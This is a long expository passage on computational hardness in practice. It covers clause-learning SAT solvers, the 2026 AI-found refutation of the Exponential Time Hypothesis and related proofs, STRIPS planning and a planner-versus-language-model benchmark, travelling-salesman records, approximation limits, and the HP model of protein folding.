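Suppose the solver takes the example's variables in alphabetical order and tries true before false. It sets a, b and c to true, which doesn't yet force any other values. When it sets d to true, clause 4 requires f to be true and clause 5 requires it to be false, so this branch fails. When it sets d to false, clauses 2 and 3 require opposite values of e. The solver goes back to c, changes it to false and reaches the same two contradictions, then repeats all of this with b false. It abandons a = true only after eight dead ends.

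The variables b and c did not cause the dead ends. If 30 such irrelevant variables were assigned between a and d, plain backtracking would reach 2³¹ dead ends, about two billion.

*Clause learning*, which solvers adopted in the 1990s, avoids the repetition. At the first dead end, the solver traces the contradiction back to its causes. Clauses 4 and 5 differ only in f, which can satisfy just one of them, so the part they share, "not a, or not d", must be true. The solver adds this to the formula as clause 6. This clause involves only the choices for a and d, so the solver goes straight back to a, drops its choices for b and c, and uses clause 6 to set d to false. Clauses 2 and 3 now require opposite values of e, and together they give "not a, or d". Combined with clause 6, this leaves "not a".

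That learned clause rules out half of all assignments, those in which a is true. The solver has reached two dead ends instead of eight, and it would still have reached only two with 30 bystander variables.

### Hard formulas and easy ones

How well this works depends greatly on the formula. One way to study the variation is to draw clauses at random, each containing three different variables, with each variable negated with probability 1/2. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)^m solutions on average. Above about 5.19 clauses per variable, this average is less than one, and nearly every large formula is unsatisfiable.

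The actual change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable comes earlier, near 4.27 clauses per variable. (*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives about 4.26.) The average number of solutions is misleading because a few formulas have an enormous number of them. With 200 variables and 900 clauses, the average is about 100 million, yet most such formulas have none.

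In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured how long backtracking took on random formulas and found a sharp peak near this *phase transition*. Formulas with few clauses have so many solutions that the solver soon finds one, and formulas with many clauses lead to contradictions after a few choices. Near the transition, the solver can make many choices before a contradiction rules them out.

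Formulas from industry are quite different from random ones. To check whether a chip with 20,000 wires can reach a forbidden state within 50 clock cycles, an engineer can give each wire one variable per cycle, a million in all, and write clauses for the gates that connect them. Clause-learning solvers can often solve such formulas, including some with several million variables. In practice, the same programs cannot solve a random unsatisfiable formula with two thousand variables near the transition.

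Part of the explanation is that a chip is built from modules, each connected mainly to its neighbours. Dias and Lima show how much such a structure can reduce the search. If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50, and no clause mentions variables from both, there are 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments to try instead of 2¹⁰⁰, about 560 trillion times fewer. Real designs never divide so neatly, but random formulas typically don't divide at all, because a large share of the clauses mention variables from both groups however the groups are chosen. Nobody has a full theory of which industrial formulas are easy.

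Some formulas that are hard for a solver are easy for a person. Suppose 21 guests each need their own room in a hotel with 20 rooms. A person can see at once that this is impossible. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps needed to show this by *resolution*, the rule that combined clauses 4 and 5 above, grows exponentially with the number of rooms. A solver that relies only on clause learning therefore also needs exponentially many steps. This lower bound applies only to resolution, and a counting argument proves the same result in one line.

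One of the best-known uses of a SAT solver concerns whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is to decide whether the numbers from 1 to N can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. This is a 3-SAT problem. If x₃ means that 3 is red, and likewise for the other numbers, the triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses, "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" and "not x₃, or not x₄, or not x₅". In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that such a colouring exists for N = 7,824 but not for N = 7,825. The formula for 7,825 has 18,944 clauses, and there are about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings to exclude. Their program split the problem into about a million cases and ran a clause-learning solver on each. The computation took about two days on 800 processors.

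Anyone can confirm the result for 7,824 by checking one colouring against 9,465 triples. The proof for 7,825 ran to about 200 terabytes, and a separate program had to check it. Because satisfiability is in NP, every satisfiable formula has a short certificate, but nobody knows how to provide one for every unsatisfiable formula.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Solvers tuned to industrial formulas don't change the worst case, where theorists have made slower progress. In 1985 Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer reduced the number of steps for 3-SAT from 2ⁿ to about 1.618ⁿ. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gives 2^(0.4092n), or about 1.328ⁿ, as the best bound for a deterministic method before the events of October 2026, and 2^(0.3865n) for a randomized one. A machine that can exhaustively search 84 variables in a year would reach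 about 120, 207 and 219 with these three methods.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements could not make the coefficient of n in the exponent arbitrarily small. Their *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, or ETH, states that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in time proportional to 2^(εn). ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow a running time such as 2^√n.

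ETH became popular because theorists could use it to derive lower bounds for other problems. A standard translation turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a three-colouring problem on a network whose size is proportional to n + m. If someone could colour networks in *subexponential* time, meaning that the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of the network's size, they could also solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. (The sparsification lemma extends this argument to formulas with far more clauses than variables.) So, under ETH, three-colouring takes exponential time too. Translating 3-SAT into the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point exactly once in a network drawn without crossings squares the size, so ETH rules out only exponents that grow more slowly than the square root of the network's size. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead,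 Long Live SH* that hundreds, if not thousands, of lower bounds rested on ETH.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude research model, which found it on 16 October 2026 after writing 14 million tokens without human input. (Here o(n) means any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows.) An OpenAI model independently found a proof at about the same time, and both companies published their results in the last week of October. Each algorithm takes 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) steps, where O allows for a constant factor in the exponent. Each also counts the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

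Both companies had proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line, but understanding the proofs took longer. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. For ETH, it approached Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, the journalist 许 (2026) writes that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

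### How the algorithms work

OpenAI's main algorithm gradually changes a formula that does not divide into independent parts into one that does. Dias and Lima explain this with three variables, x, y and z, and two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses, but that total can't be found by counting the solutions to each clause separately, because both contain y.

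The algorithm introduces a parameter T and replaces y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz. It also replaces true and false with 1 and 0, and "or" with a formula that gives the same results for those two numbers. Each assignment now has a numerical score instead of passing or failing. Of the five satisfying assignments, three score 1 for every value of T, and the two with y true and z false score 1 − T each. The three that don't satisfy the formula score 0, so the total is 5 − 2T.

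At T = 0 this is the wanted count. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "z or z", which doesn't contain y, so the puzzle splits into two parts. There are three good assignments for x and y and one for z, for a product of 3. The total is linear in T, so the algorithm can do the easier count at T = 1 and use the value and slope there to recover the wanted count, 5.

A large formula gives a more complicated curve and needs several dial positions. No single position cuts every link between teams, so the algorithm also uses a few summaries, such as how many variables in a team are true. It tries every combination of summary values and counts each team separately for each combination. It must also compute how fast the curve changes at each position, which takes a lot of computation because a small turn of the dial reconnects the teams. Smaller teams need more summaries, and fewer summaries or dial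 positions mean more work on the rates of change. OpenAI's proof keeps the work for all three tasks far enough below 2ⁿ that the exponents become a vanishing fraction of n. An appendix proves a slightly better bound with a different method.

Anthropic's algorithm divides the formula into groups that share information in pairs and arranges the groups in a square grid. It rewrites the condition that groups must match on the information they share as a sum of terms, some with minus signs. For each term, it merges either every row or every column into a single group, whichever takes less computation, then repeats the process on the smaller set of groups. According to Majdoddin, each extra level of recursion squares the number of groups and divides the exponent by about √2.

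That explains the square root in the running time. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the exponent shrinks like one over the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. Making the exponent ten times smaller requires a number of groups with a hundred times as many digits.

### Faster only on impossible inputs

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out how large a formula must be before OpenAI's method differs from exhaustive search. The algorithm in the main text searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, and the one in the appendix does so on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The second limit has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The algorithm that refutes ETH therefore tries all the assignments on every formula that fits into a computer.

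Computer scientists call such a method a *galactic algorithm*, one that beats its rivals only on inputs too large ever to occur. Anthropic's algorithm is galactic too. Majdoddin compares the main part of its proven running time with the best earlier methods for counting solutions. When a formula has as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's bound is better only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. He tightens the construction and lowers this threshold to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶, which is still far too large for any real formula. He also proves, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm based on the same kind of grid gains an advantage on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better bookkeeping alone will not make the approach practical.

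Even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound's exponent for a million variables would be about 0.71n, much worse than the 0.4092n that theorists already had. It would not match the earlier bound until around 10⁶⁵ variables.

So an algorithm with a better growth rate can be less practical to run. Clause learning takes exponential time in the worst case, yet it handles chip designs with millions of variables. The new algorithms have a better growth rate than any earlier method but are impractical for any real use.

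The refutation changed what theorists can assume. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. For 3-SAT, it rules out running times of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithms are slower than that, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n. Under this hypothesis, most of the old lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. For example, the exponent for the round trip still can't grow as slowly as n^0.49.

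Some questions reopened, including whether Cluster Editing has an algorithm subexponential in k. The task is to add or delete at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Researchers had once conjectured that such an algorithm exists, but ETH had seemed to rule it out. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one, using the new 3-SAT algorithms.

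Similar results have not been obtained for other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) cites problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. The natural way to express connectedness for n points takes about n log n variables, and with that many variables the new bound is no longer subexponential in n.

### P versus NP after the autumn of 2026

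ETH would have implied P ≠ NP, but its failure does not imply P = NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would need an exponent proportional to log n, whereas the new exponents are nearly as large as n. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and that a theorem about matrices then raised it to 96.

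Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of that theorem, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. It concerns the determinant and the *permanent*. For a table with rows a b and c d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For n rows, each adds up n! products, but the permanent has no minus signs. If the table shows which of n workers can do which of n jobs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the permanent counts the ways to give each worker a different job they can do.

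Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can turn most of the table's entries into zeros and find the determinant in about n³ steps. The permanent lacks this property, much as Rule 30 lacks the property that gives Rule 150 its shortcut, and the best known methods for computing it take about 2ⁿ steps. The determinant belongs to VP, which is roughly the class of algebraic expressions that a computer can evaluate with polynomially many additions and multiplications. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, which contains VP. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent lies outside VP.

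The new proofs show that he was right. Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, where Ω hides a constant factor, and that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker. Anthropic's bound grows faster than every polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. Like the ETH result, it concerns how the number of operations grows. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound for a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would be about 500,000 operations, fewer than the table has entries.

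Nobody has proved that the obvious kind of shortcut is missing for Rule 30 or 3-SAT, but there is now such a proof for the permanent. It applies only to methods that add and multiply. It doesn't limit ordinary programs, which can also inspect the digits of a number and decide what to do next. Peter Bürgisser proved that if VP equalled VNP, every problem in NP would have efficient circuits. The new result, that VP and VNP differ, rules out that way of proving that all NP problems are easy, but it doesn't prove that any of them is hard.

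Complexity theorists also know why many of their methods cannot settle P versus NP. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) lists three barriers. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found that the kind of argument behind the time hierarchy theorem would still work if every program could consult an outside source of instant answers. P equals NP with some such sources but not with others, so an argument that works with all of them cannot settle the question. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that if a broad family of arguments about circuits succeeded, it would also break the pseudorandom functions that cryptographers rely on. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the 1975 barrier to many algebraic techniques.

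P versus NP is still open, and experts disagree about how close a proof is. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the fastest way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Aaronson had never expected proving such a lower bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off (Aaronson, 2026). Fortnow considers the problem far out of reach.

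One way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits whose number of gates grows faster than any polynomial in the input size. Maier writes that the best lower bounds for general circuits are only a little above three gates per input bit for any explicit problem.

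## Planning and routing: hard to do perfectly, often easy to do well

A satisfiability solver looks for one assignment of values to variables, while a planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. That sequence can be extremely long.

In STRIPS, a planning language that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971, a state is a list of conditions, each true or false, such as "the truck is in Paris". Every action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the action can happen, and *effects*, the conditions it makes true or false. Driving the truck from Paris to Lille has the precondition "the truck is in Paris", and its effects are to make that condition false and "the truck is in Lille" true. The starting state, the actions and the goal determine whether a plan exists, so the question is computation-limited.

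A short description can allow a huge number of states. With one truck, ten parcels and twenty cities, each parcel can be in any of the cities or in the truck, which makes 20 × 21¹⁰ states, more than 300 trillion. The description needs only 230 conditions, 20 for the truck and 21 for each parcel. One more parcel adds 21 conditions and multiplies the number of states by 21. (This problem is easy all the same. If roads connect all the cities, the truck can deliver the parcels one at a time.)

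Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. A program needs only modest memory to decide this. For example, to find out whether some plan of at most 1,024 steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks whether 512 steps are enough for each half. It splits each half in the same way until only single actions remain, storing just one halfway state per level. A plan for the truck never needs to visit a state twice, so 230 levels are enough and the halfway states fit into 7 kilobytes, although the running time would be astronomical.

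For the other half of the proof, Bylander wrote the steps of a Turing machine with a limited tape as STRIPS actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. STRIPS plans can be exponentially long, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A description of the puzzle with 40 discs fits on a few pages, but the shortest plan has about 1.1 trillion moves. Unlike a satisfiable formula, a solvable planning problem may not have a short certificate.

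Few restrictions make planning easier. Bylander found that it stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. If actions can make conditions true but never false, a plan needs no more actions than there are conditions, so the problem is in NP. It is still NP-complete, because an action may require a condition to be false after an earlier action has permanently made it true. If actions also never require a condition to be false, no action can block another, and a program can take every available action until nothing new becomes true. Many planning programs use this last case to guide their search. They ignore whatever the actions make false, find a plan for the simplified problem, and first explore the states from which that plan is short.

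Finding the shortest plan can be hard even when finding some plan is trivial. Suppose a shop sells only bundles of three items, and a customer has a long shopping list. Buying every bundle gets everything on the list. In STRIPS terms, each purchase is an action with no preconditions and three effects, and Bylander showed that finding the fewest purchases that cover the list is NP-hard.

### The blocks world

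Since the 1960s, the toy example planning researchers have used most is rearranging blocks on a large table. Each block stands on the table or on another block. A move takes one block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another uncovered block. The goal is a particular arrangement of towers.

Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up always works. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, note that this method takes linear time and at most two moves per block. But it can make far more moves than necessary. To swap the top two blocks in a tower of 100, it makes 198 moves when four are enough.

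A better method leaves a block alone if it and everything below it are already in place. Any plan has to move each of the other blocks at least once, and this method moves each at most twice, so its plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

Gupta and Nau give an example with five blocks:

```
start         goal

A             A
B   D         E   D
C   E         B   C
```

Only C is in place, so every plan needs at least four moves. Four are not enough, because A would have to move straight to its final place on top of E. E would have to be on B by then, and it can't move there while A is still on B. Five moves are enough: A to the table, B to the table, D onto C, E onto B, A onto E. The simple method puts A, B and D on the table and then builds the two towers, which takes six moves.

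The hard part is choosing which blocks to put aside. At the start, A is above C, which D needs, and D is on E, which A needs. Gupta and Nau call this a *deadlock*. Moving either block to the table breaks it, but A is also in its own way, so a planner that starts with D has to put A aside as well and uses six moves. In a large problem, many deadlocks overlap, and moving one block may break several. Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard by translating into it the problem of closing the fewest one-way streets in a city so that nobody can drive in a circle.

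In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux solved problems with ten thousand blocks in a second, using methods that guarantee a plan at most twice the minimum length. On large problems, the average plan was much closer to the minimum. Their program for finding the shortest plans, which they make available in *Blocks World*, can handle about 150 blocks.

### Planning programs and language models

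Until recently, language models were poor at planning. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine of them with the planning program Fast Downward and concluded that they needed help from such programs to perform consistently. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reached a different conclusion with newer models, some of which they added in 2026. They wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds and gave each planning program 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. They repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a planning program. A separate program checked the language models' plans.

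| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 (language model) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 (language model) | 20 | 0 |

The 45 blocks-world problems in this test had up to 477 blocks. Scorpion Maidu solved 29 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34, although the table-first method would solve all of them almost instantly. A general planning program like Scorpion Maidu gets only the rules and has to search. Gemini often used the table-first method, which the planners didn't have. Even when the names were random, it frequently recognised the blocks world from the structure of the rules.

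In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse, no simple recipe is known, and Scorpion Maidu led by 22 to 15. But whether a simple recipe exists doesn't explain all the results. Fetching passengers one at a time always works in a set of 45 lift problems, yet Gemini solved only 36 of them, while all three planners solved every one.

The planners typically needed seconds on a single core, while the language models ran on large clusters of graphics processors and used orders of magnitude more energy. The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues write that planning programs still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan.

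### Shortest tours

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. For 22 cities, a program that checked the 2.6 × 10¹⁹ possible tours one by one, at a billion per second, would take roughly the 1,000 years that The Washington Post once wrote a laptop would need, but nobody solves large cases that way.

Most practical methods start with some tour, remove a few of its links, reconnect the pieces in a shorter way, and repeat. On random maps, swapping two links at a time typically produces a tour about 5 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and longer chains of swaps reduce the excess to about 2 per cent. With more work, such methods get far closer. One test case, from a chip-design application at Bell Laboratories, has 85,900 points. According to the University of Waterloo's list of records, David Johnson found a tour for it in June 1991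 that was 0.09 per cent too long. Several teams made tiny improvements before Keld Helsgaun's program LKH found an optimal tour in May 2004.

Nobody knew then that it was optimal. The proof took from February 2005 to April 2006 and used about 136 years of processor time.

Such proofs find a length that no tour can be shorter than. For example, suppose there are two groups of three towns, with 1 kilometre between towns in the same group and 10 kilometres between towns in different groups. Each road gets a number from 0 to 1, including fractions, where 1 means the tour uses the road and 0 means it doesn't. The numbers on the roads at each town must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves each town once. The numbers that give the shortest total length, 6 kilometres, make a separate loop in each group, which isn't a tour.

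We can add a rule that every tour obeys, which is that the numbers on the long roads between the groups must add up to at least 2. The numbers on all the roads add up to 6, because those at each of the six towns add up to 2 and every road is counted at two towns. At least 2 of those 6 are on long roads, so the total length is at least 20 + 4 = 24 kilometres. A tour of 24 kilometres exists, so it is the shortest possible, and we can prove this without checking all 60 tours.

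Allowing fractions makes the method fast, because a computer can find the best fractional solution efficiently even on a large map. The program keeps adding rules, called *cutting planes*, that exclude fractional solutions but no tours. When more rules help too little, it splits the problem in two, for example into tours that use a certain road and tours that don't, and continues with each part.

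In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) stored the proof that no shorter tour exists in a compressed file of 8.1 megabytes, which an independent program can check in about 569 hours. The proof about red and blue numbers in the previous section takes up 200 terabytes, though it also shows that something does not exist.

In 2025 a team solved a case of almost the same size with real walking times. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the length as 15,386,177 seconds, or just over 178 days, and calls the case the largest based on a road map to be solved to proven optimality. According to the university's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun had a tour that was 0.09 per cent too long an hour after he received the data in December 2024. By the next day he had merged 47 tours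 into an optimal one. The team finished the proof the following March, using about 44 years of processor time. The proof did not shorten the tour, so it was worth doing only for someone who needed to be certain or wanted to improve the methods.

The methods have improved. A tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments in 2021 took 97 years of processor time and 386,025 subproblems. The Korean tour took 2,121 subproblems, partly because the program tried 16 ways of splitting a problem before choosing one. The team does not know how much of the reduction was due to luck.

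A good lower bound is useful even when nobody can close the gap between it and the best known solution. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives a lower bound that proves Helsgaun's best tour is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour.

### Guarantees and their limits

LKH does not guarantee a near-optimal route on a new map, whereas an *approximation algorithm* runs in polynomial time and guarantees, for every input, an answer within a stated factor of the best. The improved blocks-world method is an approximation algorithm with a factor of two.

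A problem called Vertex Cover can also be solved to within a factor of two of the best answer. A city wants to put as few cameras as possible at its junctions so that every street has a camera at one end or both. It can pick any street without a camera, put cameras at both ends, and repeat until every street has one. The streets it picks share no junctions, so any solution needs a separate camera for each of them, and this method uses at most twice the minimum.

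Other problems are hard to solve even approximately. Suppose that, among 50 towns, some pairs are 1 kilometre apart and all other pairs are 10,000 kilometres apart. If a round trip through every town can use only the short roads, the best tour is 50 kilometres long. Otherwise, every tour is at least 10,049 kilometres long. A method that guaranteed a tour within 200 times the best would return one of at most 10,000 kilometres in the first case, so its result would show whether such a round trip exists, which is an NP-complete question. The same argument works for any other fixed factor, but it relies on unrealistic distances. For straight-line distances on a flat map, polynomial-time methods can get within any chosen percentage of the best tour.

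Between these extremes, theorists look for the exact approximation factor at which a problem becomes hard, which they have known for 3-SAT since the 1990s. If every clause has three different variables, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even for formulas that some assignment satisfies completely. His proof builds on the *PCP theorem*, which shows how to translate any formula into one that either is satisfiable or has no assignment satisfying more than a fixed fraction of its clauses.

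For many other problems, a gap remained between the best algorithm and the best proof of hardness. In Max-Cut, the task is to divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum. It places each person on a sphere in many dimensions so that the total score of all rival pairs is as large as possible. A pair scores 0 if the two rivals are at the same point, 1 if they are at opposite points and something in between otherwise. The total is at least the number of pairs the best division separates, because putting that division's two teams at opposite poles would score 1 for each separated pair.

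A random plane through the centre then divides the people into two teams. A pair of rivals 134 degrees apart has a score of 0.847, and the plane separates them with probability 134/180, or 0.744, which is 0.878 times their score. No other angle gives a noticeably lower ratio.

*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) reports that earlier hardness proofs ruled out guarantees above 16/17 (about 0.941) for Max-Cut, so a method that guaranteed 0.9 was still conceivable. For Vertex Cover, they ruled out factors below √2 (about 1.414), while the best known algorithms achieved 2.

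### The Unique Games theorem

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close many of these gaps at once. It can be illustrated with a network of clocks that have only an hour hand, where each link specifies how many hours one clock should be ahead of another. If some setting satisfies every link, it is easy to find. One can set the first clock to any hour, work out the others from it, and try another hour if there is a conflict, which takes at most twelve attempts.

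If one link in a hundred is wrong, this method breaks down, because one wrong link in a chain spoils every clock after it and nobody knows which links are wrong. Khot conjectured that the problem then becomes extremely hard. For a pair of percentages such as 99 and 1, his conjecture says that if the dials have enough positions, it is NP-hard to tell a network in which some setting satisfies 99 per cent of the links from one in which no setting satisfies more than 1 per cent. Twelve positions would be too few, since a random setting satisfies a twelfth of the links on average. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) sets out the formal version, in which a link can prescribe any one-to-one matching between the positions of its two clocks. These problems are called unique games because each position at one end of a link allows a unique position at the other.

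On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that gives a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT formulas into these networks for any two such percentages. The proof has been checked in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote on 7 October that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and found the text almost unreadable.

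Theorists had already worked out that the Unique Games theorem would imply that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than the Goemans–Williamson kind of algorithm does for Max-Cut and a large family of similar problems. The best possible guarantee for Max-Cut is therefore 0.878 of the maximum, and no such method can guarantee a fixed factor below two for Vertex Cover. According to Fortnow's list of the October results, OpenAI also proved both limits without relying on the Unique Games theorem. These are worst-case limits, so a program can still do much better on the networks people actually have.

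The same proofs cover the problem of closing the fewest junctions so that nobody can drive in a circle. Guaranteeing an answer within any fixed factor of the minimum is NP-hard. Closing streets instead of junctions is equally hard, because each version translates exactly into the other. In Gupta and Nau's translation to the blocks world, the fewest streets to close become the fewest extra moves, meaning moves beyond the one that each misplaced block needs. So unless P = NP, no fast method can keep the number of extra moves within a fixed multiple of the minimum. Keeping the total number of moves within twice the minimum is still easy, because a plan never needs more extra moves than it has misplaced blocks.

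## Protein folding: a search problem that learning from data largely bypassed

Like the search for a shortest tour, protein folding seems to require finding one right answer among an astronomical number of candidates, yet a protein usually folds within seconds.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred. Twenty kinds are common, so biologists write a protein's *sequence* as a string of letters, one per amino acid. The chain folds up in water, and its *structure* is the position of every atom in the folded molecule. Drug designers want to know the structure because it largely determines what the protein does, including which other molecules it binds. Reading a sequence from DNA is cheap, but measuring a structure in the laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers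 had measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that the sequence can be enough to determine the structure. He unfolded ribonuclease A, an enzyme with 124 amino acids, using chemicals that also broke the four links between its eight cysteines (one of the twenty kinds of amino acid). When he removed the chemicals, the cysteines formed the same four links again, out of 105 possible ways to pair up, and the enzyme worked as before.

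Only the sequence and the surrounding solution had guided the chain's folding. A reasoner with unlimited computation who knew both could therefore work out the structure from the laws of physics, which makes the problem computation-limited. Some proteins are exceptions. In prion proteins, which cause mad cow disease, the same sequence can fold into two lasting shapes, so the reasoner would also need to know the molecule's history.

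### Levinthal's count

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal explained in *How to Fold Graciously* (1969) why a protein cannot find its structure by trying every shape. He considered a protein with 150 amino acids and about 2,000 atoms. Known bond lengths, and the fact that certain groups of six atoms lie flat, reduce the atoms' 6,000 coordinates to about 450 angles. Of these, 300 are rotations along the chain. Ten settings for each rotation give 10³⁰⁰ shapes, the figure Levinthal used. He estimated that a protein has time to try at most about 10⁸ of them before it reaches its final state.

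Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, assumes far fewer shapes, 10⁷⁰ for a protein with 100 amino acids, and allows 10⁻¹¹ seconds for each. Trying them all would still take 10⁵⁹ seconds, or more than 10⁵¹ years, whereas most proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds.

Levinthal had an answer to his own paradox. He thought that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest. On this account, the final shape doesn't have to be the one with the lowest energy. It only has to be stable enough to last. As an illustration he described an enzyme that refolded best at 37 °C and much more slowly above that, although once folded it stayed intact up to 90 °C. Some mutant versions refolded only below 37 °C and were then stable up to 90 °C as well. (The slow step was the joining of two chains, so this is better evidence about assembly than about the folding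 of a single chain.)

Dill (1997) points out that Levinthal treated reaching the lowest energy and folding quickly as mutually exclusive. If the folding route decided the final structure, that structure could depend on the chain's starting arrangement as well as its sequence. Later work showed that a protein can both fold quickly and reach its lowest energy.

### Folding on a grid

To find out how hard the search can be, theorists study a much simpler chain, called the *HP model*. Each amino acid is a bead of one of two kinds, H (hydrophobic, or water-avoiding) or P (polar, which mixes with water). The chain lies on a grid, with consecutive beads on neighbouring points and no two beads on the same point. A fold's score is the number of pairs of H beads that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The model counts these pairs because the hydrophobic parts of a real protein tend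 to gather on the inside. The best fold has the highest score.

Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* uses the chain HPPH as the simplest example:

```
H   H        H
|   |        |
P---P        P---P---H

score 1      score 0
```

After its first step, this chain can go straight, left or right at each of the two remaining steps, so it has nine possible shapes on a flat grid. Only the U on the left and its mirror image score a point. Each additional bead multiplies the number of shapes by about 2.6, so a chain of 100 beads has more than 10⁴⁰ shapes.

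A given fold's score can be checked by counting, so deciding whether some fold scores at least k is in NP. In 1998 two teams proved it NP-complete. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998), in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, proved it for the flat grid by translating the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once into a folding problem. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved it for the three-dimensional grid, showing that it is hard to tell whether the H beads can fill a solid cube.

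Karplus explains that the difficulty comes from contacts between distant parts of the chain. Suppose a chain has 100 links with three positions each. If the energy depended on each link separately, a program could choose the best position for each link in turn, using only 300 energy values. If it depended on pairs of consecutive links, the program could work along the chain with a running table, using 99 × 9 = 891 values. But in a folded protein, amino acids from opposite ends of the chain may touch. Neither method works then, because a choice at one end can spoil a contact at the other.

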